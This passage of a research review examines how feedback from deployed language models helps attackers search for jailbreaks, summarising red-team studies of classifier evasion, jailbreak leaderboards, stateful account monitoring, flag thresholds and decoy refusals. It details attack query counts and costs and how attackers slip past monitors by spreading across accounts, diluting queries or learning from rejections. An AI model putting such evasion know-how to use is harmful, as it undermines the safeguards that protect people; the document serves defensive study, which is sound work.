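Some of OpenAI's other models let developers turn reasoning off, but the token probabilities available in that mode have varied. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of each chosen token, but three gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The errors look more like software faults than a policy on disclosure.

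There is less evidence on Google. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin described an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini. A reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not support them yet. Google's native interface may behave differently.

Providers have restricted access to reasoning more consistently. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Developers can request a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, but may have to verify their organisation first. OpenAI gives safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. It also cited competitive advantage when it introduced its o1 models. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* interprets this as preventing other companies from training on the reasoning. The policy does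 not cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for others to run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks some of the services that host it to return the raw reasoning by default.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Thinking* now states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and on newer Claude models callers receive it only if they request it.

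Kaneko and Baldwin did not test summaries, so their results cannot show how much these changes help. A summary is much shorter than the original reasoning, but it might keep the part an attacker most wants, such as the model's reason for refusing. Attackers can also still learn about the length of the hidden reasoning, because OpenAI reports exactly how many reasoning tokens a model used and Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it returns none of it. Long reasoning before a refusal might suggest that the request was borderline.

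Hiding the reasoning has also failed outright at least once. In August 2026, TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) reported that security researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from major providers' services. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) quotes a security firm saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since deployed fixes.

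### Applying the counts to a live service

Someone attacking GPT-6 Astra today is probably closest to the text-only condition, where a search took about a thousand queries. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because all seven targets date from 2024 or early 2025 and providers have since changed their models and safety training.

Kaneko and Baldwin's measure of success probably makes jailbreaks look easier than they are. The moderation service can flag a response as violent or abusive even if it contains no usable instructions, and it does not check whether instructions would work. An attacker who needs a correct, detailed answer might have to continue long after the first flag.

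The experiment also included no separate safety classifiers, which should take extra queries to get past. But a block notice that names the policy area gives the attacker a clear signal that none of the four disclosure levels contained.

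## Outside tests of safeguards on deployed models

Separate safety classifiers can make a search for jailbreaks far longer without stopping it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on the classifiers protecting two commercial services. The attacker learned from each query only whether the classifier had blocked it. The paper reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

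Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed only about a thousand queries when they saw nothing but text, although the targets and measures of success differ too much for a precise comparison. A dollar bought about 2,000 of the institute's queries against Anthropic's system and 3,800 against OpenAI's, so a high query count alone costs an attacker little money.

Human red-teamers, who pose as attackers, had found only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers in more than 3,700 hours of testing. Anthropic confirmed that the institute's attack was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against them. OpenAI confirmed that the same attack was the first automated one it knew of to beat the GPT-5 classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

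The institute graded answers to biological misuse questions that the search had not used, checking for specific technical details. This is a more demanding test than whether a moderation service flags the text. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers added basic prompting strategies. Against GPT-5's classifier, the average was 75.6%, and taking the best of 50 answers to each question raised it to 94.3%. In both cases the search produced a universal jailbreak, so an attacker would need to run the search only once.

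### The conditions of the test

The institute used accounts that were exempt from banning. On standard accounts, it says, repeated flags would probably lead to a ban.

The query counts also cover only one layer of defence, the classifier. A person wrote a basic jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. The institute describes jailbreaks of the model itself as much easier to develop, so including that work would probably not have changed the total much.

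The $330 and $210 figures exclude labour. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Most of them probably could not rebuild this attack from the published account, which omits the code, the attack strings and some details of the algorithm. That protection may not last, because anyone who builds a working version can rerun it for a few hundred dollars.

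Both companies have since developed mitigations for this particular attack. The query counts therefore describe the defences as they stood before those changes.

### Why the institute recommends batch-level monitoring

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because the attack is a general search procedure rather than a single input a provider could patch. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

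The theory of leakage supports this. An attacker learns nothing from a reply they could have predicted, so a search that learns from blocks has to trigger many of them. For a reply of "blocked" or "not blocked" to carry half a bit of information on average, at least 11% of queries must be blocked. Across 660,000 queries, that would be more than 70,000 blocks. A classifier that judges each input separately cannot detect this total, but hardly any honest customer would trigger that many blocks.

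Banning accounts after repeated flags is a simple form of batch-level monitoring. A provider that banned each account after 50 blocks would force this hypothetical attacker to use more than 1,400 accounts. How much that helps depends on how hard it is to get accounts and whether the provider can link them to one another.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested how well newer models resist techniques that are already public. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers tested flagship models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and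 nuclear weapons.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks. They first tested each attack on eight requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more. They then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

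| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for any plausible error in the method to explain, but FAR.AI's publicity overstates some of the results. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack universal in at least one domain, and most random attacks that succeeded did so in only one. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the two strongest models "did not fail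 once". But the leaderboard counts only attacks that reach 75%, so an attack could have worked on several requests without being counted.

The count for the weaker models is probably too low. Automated graders classified the responses, and the team checked 600 of these classifications against human labels. The graders marked 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed about a third of successes, so an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. This makes it hard to interpret the report's finding that the expert-chosen attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

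The $14,000 figure depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the models. No successes in 1,000 random attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. But an attacker can combine the techniques in more than 100 million ways. If one combination in 10,000 worked, there would be over 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

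An attacker whom one model refuses can try many others. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test in which the London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. It found that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. If one useful answer was enough to fail, the standard was very strict, because a model with a 1% chance of giving a useful answer to each request would pass only about one time in 500. The test also found that a user's stated purpose could change the rate of usable answers almost ninefold.

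### Static and adaptive tests

All the leaderboard's attacks were static, meaning nobody adjusted them in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model costs too much to repeat across so many attacks and requests. They warn that static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective.

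A static test estimates what share of a list of attacks works, but not how quickly someone could find a working attack by learning from failures. In the institute's experiments, random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers, while its adaptive search beat two of the strongest classifiers in commercial use. Providers can also improve their static test results by patching the listed attacks, so the leaderboard team adapted most published jailbreaks instead of copying them.

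*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares several types of attack on the same models. The study covered 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. Static templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Across all techniques, however, the study confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. For every model, the success rate exceeded 10% in at least one part of the study.

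These results are compatible with the leaderboard because they are individual answers across ten categories of harm, not universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains. They are also only partial evidence of how much feedback helps attackers. In the study, the three models differed mainly in how well they resisted persuasion, and much less in how well they resisted adaptive search.

In the static test, the leaderboard team found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models failed expert testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the experts also found universal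 cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6.

Part of this difference comes from access and timing. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the policy's exact wording, and could see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI then worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, and FAR.AI tested the model afterwards. Even so, a clean result on 1,500 static attacks did not mean that skilled testers would find nothing.

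OpenAI now reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts separately from results on an adaptive test, in which attackers adjust their approach over several turns (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). In the adaptive test, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass about 90% of the time with ten attempts and 37% with 100. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of security unless it is reported with the number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production.

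### How long experts need

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak rose sharply in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The technology news site UKTN (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. UK AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

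In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team attributed the improvement to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to the models becoming more capable. Because this investment is targeted, the protection can be narrow. The talk's figure of about five hours for one model applies only to a limited category of biological misuse requests. The leaderboard also suggests that newer models are not automatically safer, since Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every domain except biology.

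Published figures from 2026 do not show another rise of that size. The institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May report in The Indian Express. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the testers had often developed their GPT-5.6 jailbreaks within hours.

These times do not show a reliable trend, because they cover different kinds of harm and the testers have gained experience and tools. The testers have also had a lot of help. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and internal policy guidance, and switched off some mitigations and enforcement so that testers could probe parts of the system separately. An equally skilled outsider without that help would probably need longer.

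Companies also search for jailbreaks themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations. The final result applies only to that attack. The institute expects more testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to those it reported.

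OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, which would make a blind search take about five times as long if an attacker's inputs resembled those in the tests, though they may not. OpenAI built the static tests in Astra's system card from attacks designed to work on its earlier models. If the cyber tests were built the same way, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement.

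## Experiments on detecting a search across many queries

UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, but little published evidence shows how well it works against someone searching for a jailbreak format. Most experiments on language models cover related problems, such as detecting a harmful task that an attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces. They suggest that a provider detects more misuse by looking at a user's history than by judging each prompt alone, but attackers who know about the monitoring can weaken it. Thresholds are also hard to set, because some honest specialists trigger nearly as many blocks as a careful attacker.

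### How stateful detection works

Stateful detection is a form of batch-level monitoring that stores past queries and compares new ones with them. The system converts each query into a compact representation, usually a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar content, and scores how close the new query is to recent ones. If it is too close, the system adds a flag to the total for the account, or for a group of accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Once the total passes a threshold, the provider can send the account to a human reviewer, slow it down, restrict what it can do, or ban it.

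Checking for near-duplicate requests can expose a search because each attempt tends to revise an earlier one. But honest customers send near-duplicates too. Students paste in the same assignment, and a company's software may send one template thousands of times with a single field changed. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied, which should exclude most of the harmless repetition. It also recommends tracking sudden shifts in what a session asks for, such as a move from ordinary questions to running code.

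### Origins in image classification

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed the method for image classifiers. They trained a small neural network E to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that a rotated or brightened copy stayed close to the original. For each new query q, the system found the 50 most similar pictures in that user's history, q₁ to q₅₀, and calculated the average distance

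d(q) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖

If d(q) fell below a threshold, the system flagged the query as part of an attack, and the provider could close the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. An honest customer who sent all 50,000 would therefore expect about 50 flags, and a single flag was enough to lose an account. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

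The experiments measured the defence by how many times it caught an attacker before the attack succeeded, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. One attack, which follows the classifier's decision boundary, needed about 14,700 queries per picture and triggered 288 detections. Another needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. The system can't flag anything until it has stored 50 queries, and it emptied its store after each detection, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could.

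Attackers who knew about the defence did better. The most effective of these attacks that Chen and colleagues tried used a second neural network to disguise each query so that the pictures no longer resembled one another. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average, compared with only 12 against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels. A detector's strength therefore depends heavily on how well its representation captures what the queries have in common.

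Bans also leak information, because an attacker who sees which query triggered one learns something about which queries the detector treats as similar. Chen and colleagues estimated the leak at up to about 5.6 bits per account. They suggested delaying the ban, for example until the account's query count next reaches a power of two. This would cut the leak to at most 4.4 bits, but could also halve the number of accounts an attack needs. They thought that even without a delay, the leak was too slow to be much use to an attacker.

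Later defences revealed more to attackers about how they detect a search. Blacklight, for example, compares each query with those from all users, so opening new accounts does not help an attacker. Because it does not rely on accounts, it rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users. Its developers reported that no attack they tested succeeded, and estimated that an attacker who waited for its daily reset would need about three years. But an attacker who is not banned can keep sending queries, and each rejection reveals a little about the similarity rule. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) used this feedback to adapt six existing attacks. The best adapted attacks succeeded almost every time against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the original, whereas standard attacks had almost never beaten the strongest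 of these.

Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the defences, but their attacks still had a high success rate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these systems, so there may be limits to what any such change can achieve. A threshold loose enough to catch widely spaced attack queries will also catch honest queries that are just as far apart.

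These results apply only partly to text. The image attacks had to end at a picture close to a particular original, so their queries had to cluster. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who would accept any misclassified image would find one after about 13 random tries, and their defence would not detect the search. A jailbreak search falls between these cases, because any working format will do but an attacker often tests formats on the same few harmful requests. A detector that could separate the request from the format might recognise the request even after the format had changed completely.

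### Judging users instead of prompts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested stateful detection on language models. In their main attack, which does not involve searching for a jailbreak format, the attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, sends them to a strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers.

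Measuring this required questions that strong models could answer but would refuse, and that weak models would get wrong. Of 4,800 generated questions, about 1% met these conditions, leaving 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the splitting attack raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers would have been guesses.

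They then tested how well Meta's Llama Guard, a safety classifier, could tell the attack's split-up questions from harmless ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split-up questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.76 on split-up questions and 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

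To test the stateful version, Brown and colleagues simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and showed them together to a language model, which judged whether the user was harmful. Using this history raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts, so its advantage with histories seems to come from reasoning about how the prompts fit together.

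Brown and colleagues kept the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent because an attacker can dilute harmful queries with harmless ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each prompt gets a bell-shaped suspicion score, independent of the others, from a detector with an AUC of 0.76. Averaging 30 scores per user gives an AUC of about 0.97 if half of the attacker's prompts are harmful, but only about 0.65 if one in ten is. Keeping the most suspicious prompts prevents harmless ones from displacing them. But the researchers found that dilution still raised false positives considerably. One likely reason is that a busy, honest user will also have 30 prompts that look bad by chance.

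Detection may be easier in practice than in this test, for two reasons. First, the harmless prompts came from WMDP, a collection of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity that models usually answer. Attackers are much harder to distinguish from people who regularly ask about such topics than from ordinary customers. Second, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the split-up questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so both presumably refused about half. A provider that counted refusals per account would notice that.

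A format search should be easier to detect than a split-up task, since single jailbreak prompts were already easier to spot. Brown and colleagues' closest test to a format search used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that rewrites a request after each failure. User histories improved detection there too. But they gave each attack only twelve calls to the strong model per task, so the result is weak evidence about a search that runs to thousands of queries.

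*Magnet* (2026) also studies harmful tasks spread over many sessions, and finds that detectors fail when they judge each session separately. It warns against compressing a user's history into a single measure, because noisy content can hide the relevant signal. It proposes tracking what the user has been able to produce so far, regardless of apparent intent. This makes sense for someone assembling a weapon design piece by piece, but it would help less against a format search, because the attacker may have obtained nothing harmful until the search succeeds.

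### Keeping up with new formats

A provider can also try to reduce how long a jailbreak format works after someone finds it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as new jailbreaks replaced old ones.

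They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the fixed one missed about 4%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt gave the same result. With only a week of labelled data to start from, however, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

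This works because public jailbreaks change slowly. About 3,000 of the prompts came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for their favourites, and the researchers attached a different harmful request to each copy of a template. The detector therefore saw most templates many times. A private search can produce formats that nobody has used before, and self-training might then make detection worse, because a detector that labels a new format harmless adds that label to its own training data.

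Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to detect unfamiliar formats. When a model gives a harmful answer, this system removes the harmful request from the prompt and inserts ten others in turn, each asking for a different type of harm. If the responses cover at least five types, the system classifies the prompt as containing a universal jailbreak, which is valuable to an attacker because it works for many types of harm.

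Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers also tested active monitoring and the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful prompts from one attack and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. But because active monitoring reacts only to harmful answers, it would not detect an attacker until the search had succeeded at least once.

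Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can produce mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would contain 100 jailbreaks, but the self-trained detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it, and their detectors judge single prompts rather than accounts. Their results are therefore better evidence about people reusing known jailbreaks than about people searching for new ones.

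*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tested a defence that changes during the search. A small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model, ideally making any hidden request plainer. If the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusals of similar prompts more likely, so the attacker's next variation should be slightly less likely to succeed.

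Training on a stream of near-identical prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the system splits each training update g into a part g∥ that repeats the direction of past updates and a part g⊥ that is new, and applies

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ = 0.01, so that only 1% of the repeated part remains. Of the components Kaneko and colleagues tested by removal, this one mattered most.

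The researchers tested five search methods on three models. One method needs access to the model's internals, so they could not run it on GPT-4o mini. When testing each method, they trained the rewriter only on prompts from the other methods, so the attack was new to it. They used Llama Guard to classify each answer as harmful or not, and the figures below are averages across attacks.

| Target | No defence | Rewriting only | Rewriting that learns during the attack |
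|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Letting the defence learn during the attack cut the success rate by more than a third compared with rewriting alone. This is good evidence that a defence can learn from a search's failed attempts. But roughly three in ten attacks still worked, and some of the searches were short. PAIR had 20 attempts per request, and another method had at most 40. The success rate could be much higher after thousands of attempts.

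All users share the same rewriter, so spreading queries across accounts does not avoid the training. Sharing also means that mistakes with some users can affect others. The system treats a mistaken refusal as proof of a harmful prompt, so wrongly refusing a few biologists could make it more likely to refuse the next one. Kaneko and colleagues limit this by mixing in earlier training examples and penalising changes that take the rewriter far from its starting point. They report that the main model's fit to reference answers on harmless tasks improved slightly, but this does not measure how often it refused harmless requests.

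### False positives over a whole account

Counting flags over an account reduces some errors and magnifies others. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of an ordinary customer's queries. A customer who sends 200 queries expects one flag. If flags are independent, the number X roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the chance of reaching a threshold of 10 is

P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 9

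For λ = 1 this is about one in 9 million, so the provider would almost never act against an ordinary customer by mistake.

A biologist or security professional whose queries set off the classifier 5% of the time would average 10 flags in 200 queries and reach the threshold about 54% of the time. If the count restarts every 200 queries and they send that many each month, they have about a 90% chance of reaching the threshold at least once within three months.

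An attacker who learns half a bit from each reply, as in the earlier calculation, would have at least 11% of their queries blocked, or 22 in 200.

| Share of queries flagged | Expected flags in 200 queries | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (ordinary customer) | 1 | 1 in 9 million | effectively zero |
| 5% (specialist) | 10 | 54% | 0.3% |
| 11% (careful attacker) | 22 | 99.8% | 69% |

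A provider with a million accounts might have 1,000 such specialists and ten such attackers. A threshold of 10 would catch all ten attackers but also about 540 specialists, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. A threshold of 20 would catch about seven attackers and three or four specialists. The provider would therefore lose most of the benefit of the lower threshold unless it could review hundreds of innocent accounts.

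Counting flags over more queries separates the two groups better. Over 2,000 queries, the specialist would draw about 100 flags, give or take 10, and the attacker about 220, give or take 15. With a threshold of 150, the provider would almost never mistake one for the other. However, the provider has to keep records for longer, and a short search may finish before there are enough flags to tell the two apart.

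The estimate of one in 9 million is also too low, because real flags are not independent. A customer who starts writing a thriller about a poisoner may get flagged as often as the biologist. If that happened to one ordinary customer in 10,000, the provider would wrongly catch about one in 18,500, nearly 500 times the simple estimate.

For this reason, the first response to a high count should be easy to reverse. A provider could have someone review the account at 10 flags and save bans for much higher counts, or verify specialists in advance and give them a higher threshold. OpenAI's seven-day limit for high-risk requests to GPT-5 is similarly gradual.

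### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts, so these limits work best against long searches and may do little to hinder short ones. If the careful attacker in the table abandoned each account just before its tenth block, a search as long as UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would take about 8,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would cost far more than the queries. A search of 1,000 queries, with half of them blocked, would take only 56 accounts.

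Rate limits have the same weakness, and providers set them to accommodate large customers. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, UK AISI's 660,000 queries would take about six hours.

Brown and colleagues concede that attackers could evade their system by switching accounts, but reply that each new account needs a payment method and perhaps identity checks, and that the pattern of switching may itself look suspicious. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get, possibly by relying on the identity checks that banks already carry out. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the attackers' accounts. The attackers had split their intrusions into individually plausible requests. The case shows that account enforcement can work against a sophisticated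 group, but not how many similar campaigns go unnoticed.

Providers can also link accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses, but this can link unrelated people. Everyone at a university, for example, may appear to come from the same few addresses. Linking accounts by content avoids this problem. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts as it arrives. Regrouping everything after each new action would be too slow for live traffic, so the monitor matches each new transcript to compact summaries of existing groups. The researchers hid attacks among many harmless coding conversations and report that the monitor found misuse across many accounts in real time.

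That experiment used simulated traffic, and its attackers split up a harmful task. The queries in a format search might be easier to group, because they are variations on one another, or harder, if the attacker changes both the format and the request. Experience with image classifiers also suggests caution about immediately rejecting queries that match a suspicious group, because the attacker can learn from the rejections what counts as a match.

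### Shared accounts and private data

A business may send thousands of people's queries through one account. In the earlier example, ten ordinary employees who share an account and send 200 queries each would produce an average of 10 false flags in total, so the account would have the same 54% chance of reaching the threshold as a single specialist. Providers could use the share of queries flagged instead of the number, but this can hide an attacker in a busy account. If a company sends a million queries and averages 5,000 false flags, the total will typically vary by about 70 from chance alone, so an attacker who adds 100 flags would be hard to notice.

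A provider can instead ask the business to attach a pseudonymous identifier for the end user to each request. It could then restrict one user without cutting off the whole company. This depends on the business assigning identifiers honestly and making it hard for users to get new ones. If the business doesn't do this, the provider can still look for blocked requests that resemble one another, since one person's repeated attempts should have more in common than requests from a thousand employees that were flagged by mistake.

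Storing queries also puts customers' privacy at risk. Chen and colleagues proposed keeping only the encoded version of each query and deleting it after a set time. They estimated that storing 100 hours of queries would cost at most $0.14 a month at 2019 prices, even for the heaviest user, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. However, the encoded version of a text may still reveal a good deal about its content. Piet and colleagues say that testing a detector on providers' real traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from doing so.

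Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still run its classifiers while it handles each request and store only a count of the flags, if the agreement allows it. The provider can use this count to notice an account with hundreds of blocked requests, but cannot tell from it whether those requests were variations of one another. A reviewer also has nothing to read when an honest customer appeals. Providers could reasonably reserve these agreements for customers whose identity they have checked, and require those customers to monitor their own users.

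## Experiments on withholding or falsifying the feedback

A provider can also make replies less useful to someone searching for a jailbreak by revealing less in refusals or by replacing them with decoys, which are harmless answers that look like successful jailbreaks. Less informative refusals probably slow a search without stopping it, because the attacker still sees whether the model answered. Decoys hide that too, and in experiments they defeated many automated attacks that relied on another model to recognise success. They should work less well against attackers who know what to look for, and they give false answers to honest users whom the safeguards flag by mistake.

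### Less informative refusals

Some systems return a fixed sentence whenever a safety classifier blocks a request. The model's own refusals vary in wording, so an outsider who knows the sentence can tell whether the classifier or the model refused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) searches the replies for the exact sentence to measure how many refusals came from a classifier. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) does the same for models that read images.

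In one of the first study's tests, the classifier blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests and the model refused another 34. An outsider who can tell blocks, refusals and answers apart gets at most 1.57 bits of information per reply. If blocks and refusals looked identical, the maximum would fall to 0.96 bits. Someone who only wants to know whether a request got through would be unaffected, but someone trying to work out what the classifier can read would learn much less. In the same study, the classifier blocked 98 of 100 requests when it saw the request behind the disguise.

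Identical wording alone would not hide whether a request was blocked or refused. In that system, a blocked request never reaches the model, so the block would normally arrive sooner than a refusal. The provider would have to delay it and remove any label or billing difference that identifies the safeguard. Naming the policy area reveals even more. If a service had four equally common areas, the label would add two bits of information to every block.

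Providers can delay a ban, as Chen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, but delaying the notice of a refusal achieves little because the missing answer already shows that something went wrong. This limits what any change to refusals can achieve. For example, UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers required only the information of whether each query was blocked.

*FORK* (2026) describes a safeguard that withholds information selectively. It learns from past attacks which facts in its messages helped honest users recover from a refusal, and which were unnecessary or useful to attackers. Its instructions ask for specific rules about what to disclose, not general advice to reveal less. This seems sensible, although the same fact can help both an honest user and an attacker.

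There is little direct evidence on how much refusals help a search for jailbreaks. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments measured the value of token probabilities and reasoning, not of a refusal's wording. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, an attack that rewrites failed requests, against a filter that refused suspicious prompts. Of the attacks that succeeded, 12% did so on the first step, 36% by the third, and all by the fifth.

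The researchers conclude that PAIR used the refusals to improve its prompts. The 100% figure is weak evidence for this because the table covers only successful attacks. The timing of the successes is better evidence, and suggests that PAIR's attempts did improve. If every attempt had the same chance of success, more attacks would succeed on the first step than on any later one, but 44% succeeded on the fourth. To show that the refusals caused the improvement, the researchers would have needed to compare PAIR with a version that received no useful feedback.

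### How ProAct creates decoys

ProAct, a defence by Zhao and colleagues (October 2025, revised February 2026), tries to stop automated attacks early by making them falsely register success. Software protection tools sometimes take a similar approach. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one that never confirms it has detected an analyst, because a visible error would reveal the detection.

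ProAct has three main steps:

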